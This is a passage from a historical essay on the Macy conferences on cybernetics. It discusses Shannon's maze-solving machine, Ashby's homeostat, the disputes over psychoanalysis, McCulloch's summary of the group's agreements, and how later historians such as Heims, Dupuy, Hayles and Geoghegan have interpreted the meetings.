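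Subjective probabilities can describe how surprised a listener is by a message, but they require a list of possible messages. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who attended in 1951, thought that they therefore measured only selective information, which concerns the choice from that list. He was interested in messages that change the list, and wanted a second quantity, structural information, which concerns how the receiver should interpret a message. He compared selective information to choosing a folder from a file drawer, and structural information to adding a drawer. For example, if someone tells a story and then adds "That was a joke", the remark changes how the listener should interpret the story. MacKay proposed to measure information by its effect on the receiver.

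The chief practical objection was that measuring the effect on the receiver required a mathematical model of the receiver's mind, which nobody had. Critics could also point to a possible regress, since someone has to observe the change in the receiver, and observing it changes the observer too. The regress is less serious, because a physicist reading a thermometer faces the same problem and still gets a useful number. But without a model of the mind, MacKay had no equivalent of the thermometer, while Shannon's measure needed only frequencies. Engineers in the United States adopted Shannon's definition, though MacKay's work remained important in Britain.

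Herbert Birch, who studied animal communication, met similar objections at the same meeting. He distinguished interaction between animals from "true communication", which involves anticipation, intention and the use of symbols. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that these were ambiguous notions about minds. Eight years earlier, they and Wiener had made "purpose" acceptable by defining it in terms of observable behavior, and they wanted Birch's terms defined the same way. In 1953, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel brought the discussion back to meaning with a paper on measures of semantic information.

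### What do machines show about learning?

The group spent little of its time on robots, though they became the popular image of cybernetics. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy divided the ten meetings into units, each a presentation and the debate that followed. He counted at most five units on robots and 17 on whether a logic machine is a good model of both brains and computers.

Shannon brought a maze-solving machine in 1951, and the members quickly called it a rat. A sensing finger moved over a five-by-five grid of squares, and Shannon could plug the goal, an electrical jack, into any of them. On the first run, the finger searched for the goal by trying the directions out of each square in a set order. The machine stored the direction in which the finger had last left each square. On the next run, the finger followed the stored directions to the goal without entering the blind alleys. If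 Shannon changed the maze, new directions gradually replaced the stored ones that no longer worked.

The memory could also trap the machine in a loop. After a change in the maze, the stored directions in a block of four squares might lead clockwise from each square to the next, and a finger that entered the block would circle it forever. Shannon demonstrated such a loop and called it "a vicious circle, or a singing condition". McCulloch and Pitts had used "singing condition" for neurosis, and the members saw the resemblance. Shannon had included a circuit that broke the loop by returning the machine to exploring when it had gone too long without reaching the goal.

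Dreher points out in *History of Computer Art* that the machine could not use old experience to develop new strategies for finding its way. It therefore met half of the challenge Bateson had set in 1946. It learned a maze but did not learn to learn, so the hundredth new maze would take it as long as the first.

The homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby presented in 1952, had no such memory. It consisted of four connected electrical units, each with a magnet that moved a needle, and each unit's output affected the others. When a needle went beyond its limits, a stepping switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until the whole system settled. Ashby called this "ultrastability". He compared an animal to an engineer at a ship's control panel, who has to keep every dial within safe limits. He could treat one unit as the animal and the other three as its environment, or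 the reverse.

Ashby asked whether an organism can always find a response that cancels what its environment does to it. Bigelow answered, "In general, no." Pitts observed that a solution must exist for any organism that goes on living. Both then pressed Ashby to explain in what sense the homeostat learned. Dreher reports that the audience expected the machine to have a memory, so that it could avoid repeating what had already failed. Instead, it responded to each disturbance as if it were new.

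Each of the homeostat's four switches had 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations. If one combination in 50 is stable in a given environment, a random search takes 50 tries on average. The homeostat then stays adapted for as long as that environment lasts. But if Ashby changed the environment and later restored it, the search would again take 50 tries on average, because the machine kept no record of the settings that had worked. Shannon's rat did keep a record of what had worked, so by this test it had learned something.

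The American Society for Cybernetics finds it ironic that Bigelow and Pitts asked about learning, since they had spent years criticizing psychiatrists for similar talk of inner states. The irony seems overstated, because Shannon had shown a year earlier that a memory could be a set of electrical parts, and asking where the homeostat kept its own did not require a theory of inner experience. Pitts also reminded the meeting that a machine can in principle do anything "as long as you definitely specify what you want", a conclusion he thought everybody had already reached. Learning still had no such specification. The anatomist J. Z. Young added that it was dangerous to draw conclusions about the cortex from simpler systems, which have a limited number of possibilities.

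Ashby's use of chance touched on an argument from 1951, when MacKay suggested that an automaton could reason from particular cases to general rules if it used random strategies. Leonard Savage, a statistician in the core group, replied that randomness added nothing to an imitation of human behavior and could only make problem-solving less efficient. He was clearly right in simple cases. If one method solves a problem 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, tossing a coin to choose between them succeeds 50 percent of the time, less often than always using the better method.

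But that reasoning assumes that the problem does not change in response to the solver. Von Neumann had shown in his theory of games that, in a guessing game, choosing at random protects a player from an opponent who would learn and exploit a fixed pattern. At the 1952 meeting, Ashby argued that a chess machine would need random tactics before it could beat human opponents. Savage, who missed that meeting, could have answered that a systematic search would also find moves the designer had not foreseen.

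In 1951 Savage presented a theory of decision in which people choose whatever has the greatest expected "utility", a single measure of value. McCulloch objected that decisions seldom reduce to one scale, as he had argued using his circular nets. His objection is stronger against utility as a description of how animals and people choose than as advice on how to choose, since someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the original item and less money.

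### Is psychoanalysis a science?

Kubie's presentations fill about a sixth of the published transcripts, more than those of any other participant. In 1949 he described neurosis as the pursuit of goals in symbolic form. For example, a man who wants to feel secure pursues money because it stands for security, but when he gets it he feels no safer, and perhaps more anxious. An engineer might compare him to a heating system that regulates the wrong room because its thermostat is there. Kubie deliberately left feedback out of his talk because he feared that the group would simplify neurosis to fit mathematical treatment.

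The same meeting included the only explicit discussion of the observer in the series. Kubie said that a therapist affects what he observes and must remain as detached as possible, and Wiener brought up measurements in other sciences that disturb the thing measured. Stroud had described a gunner placed between a radar set and an anti-aircraft gun, and asked what kind of machine the man in the middle was. Fremont-Smith replied that the man was never only between two machines, because the person studying him also influenced him. Stroud was willing to treat a human observer as a noisy, erratic set of instruments, but Fremont-Smith thought scientists should instead use what was known about human beings.

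In 1950 Kubie argued that people have two symbolic functions, language and neurosis, and that both operate in the same utterance, so a remark about the world is also a remark about the speaker. Pitts answered that he could find no coherent theory in psychoanalysis, and Bateson said he could find no objectivity in its principles. Because Bateson was a social scientist, his criticism suggests that the dispute was not simply between natural and social scientists.

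Rosenblueth attacked the idea of the unconscious in 1951. He argued that a mental event either occurs or does not, and that an event which leaves a memory but remains unconscious is nonsense. This argument confuses whether an event occurs with whether the person can report it. The loops in McCulloch and Pitts's model could retain a trace of a past signal without anything in the model amounting to awareness. Temple Burling, who read the transcripts in 1954, wrote to McCulloch that he was surprised to find the group stuck on the unconscious, since he thought consciousness needed explaining instead.

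Pitts argued more convincingly that it was up to psychiatrists to show that their methods were scientific or to make them so. In 1952 Kubie responded by presenting himself as a naturalist who merely reported the facts of human nature. He complained that experimenters and mathematicians explained his facts with a simple model and grew more skeptical each time he brought them further complications. But Kubie's reports also relied on theory. In letters to other members, he interpreted their criticisms as unconscious resistance. This treats objections to his theory as evidence for it, and no observation can then count against it.

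McCulloch made this point with great hostility in "The Past of a Delusion", a 1953 speech to the Chicago Literary Club. He also called psychoanalysts greedy charlatans and speculated about Freud's sex life. He exempted Kubie, whom he had earlier praised as having the clearest head for theory of any psychoanalyst he knew. When Kubie heard of the speech, he took it as a symptom of McCulloch's personal frustrations. He later tried to get McCulloch help by arranging for psychoanalysts in Boston to meet him, "on a social pretext if necessary".

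McCulloch treated his own work differently at the last meeting, held the same year. He reported on the theory he and Pitts had developed to explain how the brain recognizes shapes and musical chords, presented other people's strong arguments against it, and conceded with good humor that it was probably wrong. He added that being open to refutation was in the best tradition of science. Physiologists could test the theory because it specified circuits and a scan lasting a tenth of a second, whereas Kubie had not offered the group a comparable test.

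### Departures, secrecy and Princeton

Neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended after 1950, so both missed Shannon's rat, MacKay's theory of information and the homeostat. Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch and Pitts late in 1951, which may explain why he missed the later meetings but not the one in March 1951. Von Neumann had always been something of an outsider in the group, with interests of his own.

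McCulloch opened the 1952 meeting by complaining that the series was losing its coherence. Conflicting schedules kept several regular members away, and von Neumann and Bavelas were working on projects too secret to discuss. The meeting also had nine guests, more than any other meeting and well above Fremont-Smith's original limit of five, so newcomers made up a larger share of the group.

The last meeting, in April 1953, took place in Princeton and was the only one outside New York. The foundation supposedly chose this location for von Neumann's convenience, since he worked there, but he had already stopped attending. The discussion was unusually lively, but Teuber, by then an assistant editor of the Transactions, thought it had so little content that he threatened to resign if the foundation published it.

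## The published record and the histories written from it

The American Society for Cybernetics reports that the foundation kept Teuber from resigning by agreeing to publish only the papers from the tenth meeting, in Princeton, without the discussion. The volume appeared in 1955. The omission was odd for a series that Fremont-Smith had designed so that participants would interrupt the speakers.

The four earlier volumes contain edited discussion. Von Foerster edited them, with Mead and Teuber as assistant editors from 1950. Speakers revised their own remarks before publication, and staff rearranged some of the material, so a reader cannot tell whether a sharp reply is what the speaker said at the meeting or a revision made months later. In *A Note by the Editors*, Mead, Teuber and von Foerster (1951) cautioned readers that the volume was only a partial account of the group's conversations.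 But a notice in *The Psychiatric Quarterly*, quoted by the distributor Les presses du réel, praised the "unprepared discussions" for bringing the reader into the presence of creative research.

Claus Pias, a German media historian, published a new edition of the Transactions in German in 2003 and 2004 and in English in 2016. Fredrikzon (2021), reviewing the English volume of some 700 pages, values it because readers can easily find who said what at which meeting, and even who sat where. The volume begins in 1949, with the first meeting that has transactions to reprint, although the publisher advertises it as the complete transcription of all Macy contributions. At the earlier meetings, Mead took notes in a shorthand that nobody else can read, and early attempts at recording left only fragments. McCulloch's summary of the first three meetings, compiled after the third, is still their main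 documentation.

This gap affects how important members look. Von Neumann missed the 1949 meeting and stopped coming after 1950, so at most one volume can show him in discussion. Shannon attended only three meetings, but all three were in the documented years.

Memoirs fill some of the gaps, though not reliably. Mead and Bateson gave the best-known one in a joint interview in 1976, which the web page *first and second order cybernetics* (2018) reproduces. They disagree about lunch in 1942 and about where to begin the story. Mead wants to go back to an earlier meeting, held in the basement of a psychoanalytic building in New York on the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Bateson bets that Lawrence Frank chaired those early meetings, and Mead replies that Frank never chaired anything but sat on the sidelines and made somebody else do it. Neither is a reliable witness on dates and seating after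 more than thirty years. But each had the other there to object, while von Foerster had no one present to dispute his story of Wiener's tears.

### McCulloch's summary of agreements

In an appendix to the 1955 volume, McCulloch, the chairman, tries to state what the group had agreed on. The text shows that he wrote it before the tenth and last meeting, in Princeton, although the American Society for Cybernetics treats it as a final verdict on all ten. Its title refers to the "previous nine" conferences, and McCulloch explains that he wants to refresh the members' memories and inform the guests. He also describes what "we expect" to cover at the last meeting, and hopes that by the end of it they will have agreed to use the terms "quantity of information" and "negentropy" very sparingly.

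McCulloch presents the theory of feedback as the most settled part. Because signals take time to travel, a loop that corrects slow disturbances may amplify fast ones. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has already reversed and the correction increases it. Loops that are stable separately may also be unstable together. McCulloch adds that feedback explains approach better than escape. An animal pursuing something keeps it near the center of its senses and can adjust its course, whereas a fleeing animal cannot learn in this way, and its behavior easily becomes stereotyped.

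He also reports general agreement that the crucial variable in such loops is information rather than energy. In his account of the group's discussions of speech, for example, he says that speech conveys at most about ten bits of information a second, although producing a sound indistinguishable from it takes about a thousand.

Stroud pictured memory as a series of snapshots, each a tenth of a second long and containing perhaps 1,000 bits. At that rate of 10,000 bits a second, a 70-year life of about 2.2 billion seconds would produce about 2 × 10^13 bits. Von Foerster calculated the size of the store from how quickly and through how many channels a person can reach a memory, and how fast memories fade. McCulloch reports that the two methods roughly agree on a range of 10^13 to 10^15 bits.

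The agreement is only rough, because the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. Stroud's method would give the top figure if each snapshot held about 45,000 bits instead of 1,000, and McCulloch offers 1,000 only as an example. He also says that a person permanently keeps just a few percent of the items. At 3 percent, the permanent store would hold about 7 × 10^11 bits, well below the range.

McCulloch concedes that the group stood convicted in its own eyes of "gross ignorance and worse, of theoretical incompetence", and that its consensus had never been unanimous, except on tautologies and on facts that only one member had been able to observe. He also criticizes his own proposal with Pitts that closed loops store memories, calling such loops logically sufficient to explain all memory but physiologically improbable.

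Elsewhere McCulloch presents as agreed some points that members plainly disputed. He writes that the group considered discrete signals the only way nerve cells could normally handle so much information, although Gerard had argued for the importance of continuous processes in both 1946 and 1950. He also dismisses Gestalt theory in a sentence, without mentioning that anyone disagreed. He says he is reporting what he believes the majority thought, but he judged that himself and had taken a side in both disputes.

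McCulloch explained why readers might find less agreement in the Transactions than in his summary. As chairman, he watched faces to guess who would object, then deliberately gave that person the floor. He writes that the published text shows "nary a trace" of the people who understood and agreed. If 18 people at a table of 20 accept a point and two dispute it, the transcript consists mainly of what the two said. Counting speeches is therefore a poor way to measure opinion in the group. But silence is weak evidence of assent, since Northrop fell silent because nobody was interested in his subject.

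### Heims and the social scientists

Steve Heims was a physicist who, during the Vietnam War, wanted a broader view of the direction American science had taken since 1945. He came across the Transactions and, because so many disciplines were represented in them, decided to focus his inquiry on the meetings. At first he found the group too large to write about, so he wrote a joint biography of von Neumann and Wiener instead. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims writes that when he returned to the social scientists, he contacted as many participants as he could and read their publications as contributions to progress in their fields, but the book would not cohere. Much of the social science did not convince him as science, and some of it seemed to have only "a thin scientific veneer". He put the manuscript away for a few years.

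In the version he published in 1991, Heims shifts from judging each person's contribution to examining how elite groups' shared assumptions about what is valid and valuable determine which research in a field gets funded and published. Conversation matters in this account because it is where those assumptions form and spread. He also describes the politics of the early Cold War and the interests that each member brought to the first meeting. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by Monoskop (2017), a mixture of postwar confidence and Cold War paranoia affected the group's thinking. The publisher moved the book's thesis into the title for the 1993 paperback, *Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America*.

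Several episodes fit this thesis well. Members blocked Erikson from joining because they thought he was not rigorous enough, an example of an elite group openly enforcing its standards. Bavelas arrived as a follower of Gestalt psychology and within three years was describing his experiments in the vocabulary of information theory. But there is less evidence from the meetings that the thesis holds for American social science as a whole. Parsons and Merton, the sociologists who did most to popularize systems thinking, attended only the side meeting of September 1946. Lazarsfeld, the only sociologist among the founders, dropped out. To show that the group shaped whole disciplines, a historian would have to trace its ideas through departments and funding committees after the meetings.

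Heims also criticized the cyberneticians severely. In Fredrikzon's summary, he charged that cybernetics distorted and oversimplified areas where it lacked the tools to make a lasting contribution. Wiener's own doubts about short social records and Bigelow's warning to the social scientists about mathematics support part of this charge. But it is somewhat at odds with Heims's remark about the thin veneer. If much of the social science was already unconvincing, cybernetics had less good science to distort, though it could still oversimplify the human lives that social scientists studied.

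Heims says he looks at the social sciences as an outsider, covers only part of a complex story, and does not intend the book as a source on technical details. The American Society for Cybernetics credits him as the first to treat the conferences as a historical subject and relies on his research for its guest lists, but regrets that he does not describe every meeting in equal detail. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reviewed the book in *Trusting the Material* (1992) and later wrote her own history. Most later historians dispute Heims's choice of protagonists more than his facts.

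### Logic, digits and bodies

Jean-Pierre Dupuy focuses on different participants in *The Mechanization of the Mind*. He argues that the group founded cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and that researchers in both fields later acted as if it had never existed. By his count, which the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces, brains and machines took up the larger share of the units of discussion at the ten meetings.

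| Subject | Units |
|---|---|
| A logic machine as a model of both brain and computer | 17 |
| Human and social communication | 11 |
| Analogies between organisms and machines | 7 |
| Neurosis and other mental pathology | 7 |
| Robots | at most 5 |
| Information theory | 4 |
| "Abnormal communication" | 2 |
| General epistemology | 1 |

The logic machine accounts for a little under a third of the 54 units. Communication and mental illness together account for 20, a substantial share but not enough to make the meetings mainly a project in social science. The count is imperfect because Dupuy, as he admits, devised the categories himself, and because for the first five meetings he could count only what someone happened to write down.

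His stronger evidence concerns what the members took for granted. In a *Book review* (2001) of Dupuy, Ezequiel Di Paolo describes their assumption that if the mind is a machine, it must be a logical machine. Ashby's homeostat challenged this in 1952, because it adapted through random changes in parts that did no sophisticated computing. Di Paolo compares looking for intelligence in the parts to lifting a car's hood to find its speed. He finds the same assumption in later cognitive science and AI, which supports Dupuy's claim that they descend from cybernetics. But he complains that Dupuy stops before the early years of symbolic AI, which worked by manipulating symbols according to rules, and so never quite explains why the new field rejected cybernetics.

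The assumption also had critics outside the group. At the Hixon Symposium of 1948, a separate meeting on brain mechanisms, the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley objected that the brain is always active, so a signal from the senses modifies the activity of real neurons rather than starting it. Di Paolo notes the irony that the critics there argued for self-organization and circular causation, ideas that people now associate with cybernetics itself.

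Pias goes further than Dupuy. According to Fredrikzon, Pias sees cybernetics as a combination of the McCulloch–Pitts calculus, Shannon's theory of information and the feedback theory of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, and argues that all three presuppose a digital basis. On this view, the cyberneticians had to forget whatever lies between one digital state and the next. McCulloch's claim in his summary that nerves had to work discretely offers some support. The argument is weak on feedback, because a mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine at a constant speed works continuously, and so did the loop that Wiener and Rosenblueth calculated for the cat's muscle. The members could hardly have forgotten the analog side, since Gerard kept raising it.

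Hayles (1999) argues in *How We Became Posthuman* that the decisive step was separating information from bodies. If information is a pattern that stays the same in any material, people can imagine moving a mind into a machine, an idea she finds alarming. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, an essay on her work, explains that she places the Macy meetings in the first of three waves of cybernetics. Her best evidence is the preference for Shannon's measure of information over MacKay's, which had practical reasons but was no less consequential for that.

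### Anthropologists as founders

In *Code* (2023), the media theorist and historian of science Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan traces much of what Hayles and others call posthuman in cybernetics to anthropology of the 1930s, before any engineer was involved. Mead and Bateson had studied people in Bali with film, photography and tape recorders, and tried to explain child care and mental illness by a whole network of relations instead of an individual's inner self. In a reply to commentators, Geoghegan objects that Heims often presents the human scientists as an audience for ideas from engineering. He concluded from letters and unpublished papers that Mead and Bateson played down their own part and sometimes gave mathematicians too much credit.

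*Why Is Cybernetics Still Alive?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes Geoghegan's thesis as making the human sciences the "real progenitors" of cybernetics. His own claim is more careful and easier to defend. He says that engineers who sought help from anthropologists mattered as much as anthropologists who sought help from engineers. Bateson certainly had the idea of circular causation before 1942, in his account of escalating quarrels, but he lacked a precise account of how a loop corrects itself until he got one from Rosenblueth. Geoghegan also grants that it is an open question how far scientific instruments shaped the human scientists' findings. One scientist who had worked alongside them told him privately that they never really understood the technical side of information theory.

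Whitaker also puts the origin before 1946, but in the meeting of May 1942 rather than in Bali. Whitaker argues that the conferences amplified cybernetics rather than creating it, and that they added nothing significant to what Rosenblueth had presented except the name and some notions from information theory. Information theory is a large exception. By McCulloch's account, the move from energy to information changed the subject of the meetings, and the theory of nerve nets was not part of Rosenblueth's presentation either. Whitaker is more persuasive in arguing that the members kept their professional identities as mathematicians and psychologists, and that none came out claiming to have become a cybernetician.

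This fits the view of the historian Ronald Kline, who argues that cybernetics was never one thing. His book *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* (2015) examines the divisions at the Macy meetings and follows cybernetics until it lost its standing as a universal science in the 1970s. The quarrels over Köhler, Kubie and MacKay all support his view. McCulloch's summary also supports it, less directly, because the main agreement he could report was only that the members were better acquainted and now knew how to "fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

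The anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins thinks such disagreement may have been the anthropologists' main contribution. Mead and Bateson kept citing cases from their fieldwork that did not fit a general claim. When Kubie generalized about human beings, for instance, Mead told him that other cultures did not necessarily show the contrast he was describing, but he carried on as before. Collins asks whether the counterexamples made any difference, and his own example suggests that this one did not, at least to Kubie. He values them for opening up subjects that a single theory would have closed. That describes the conversation fairly, but it would be hard to show that the counterexamples changed anyone's theory.

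### What the participants did next

Bateson provides the clearest link between the meetings and later work. In 1952 he told the group that paradox, which he considered the key to humor, was at the heart of all human communication. His theory of the double bind, published four years later, applied paradox to schizophrenia. In a double bind, a person receives messages that contradict each other at different levels and can neither obey both nor escape. Geoghegan groups the theory with work that was inspired by information science but did not necessarily use its mathematics. In a 1970 lecture, Bateson defined the elementary unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". Like MacKay's definition and unlike Shannon's, this one depends on the receiver. Bateson also called cybernetics the biggest bite from the fruit of the Tree of Knowledge in two thousand years. *Claus Pias on First-Order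 Cybernetics* quotes the remark as praise, although in the Bible eating that fruit led to the Fall.

Some of the influence was accidental. In the 1976 interview, Mead and Bateson complain that Lewin took "feedback" to mean telling a group afterward what had happened in it, and that the word entered international conferences in that sense. Lewin attended only two meetings before he died, but most office workers now know the word in his sense.

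Licklider attended one meeting as a guest and spoke about distorted speech. He later helped shape ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, but that one appearance is weak evidence that the group influenced ARPANET.

Von Foerster later founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, and his memoir in Pias (2004), *Essays and Documents*, covers both the conferences and the laboratory. He became a leading figure in second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that include their own observer. In a preface to his collected essays, Foerster (2003) remembered the Macy group as some of the most interesting people in American science.

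Historians disagree about when second-order cybernetics began. Dupuy dates it to Ashby's appearance in March 1952. The American Society for Cybernetics places its rise in the 1960s and suggests that the Macy group's hostility to talk of subjective experience had delayed it. The later date is more convincing, because Ashby showed that a system of mindless parts can adapt, whereas second-order cybernetics holds that scientists must include themselves in what they describe. Fremont-Smith's 1949 reply to Stroud about the observer had come closer to that idea.
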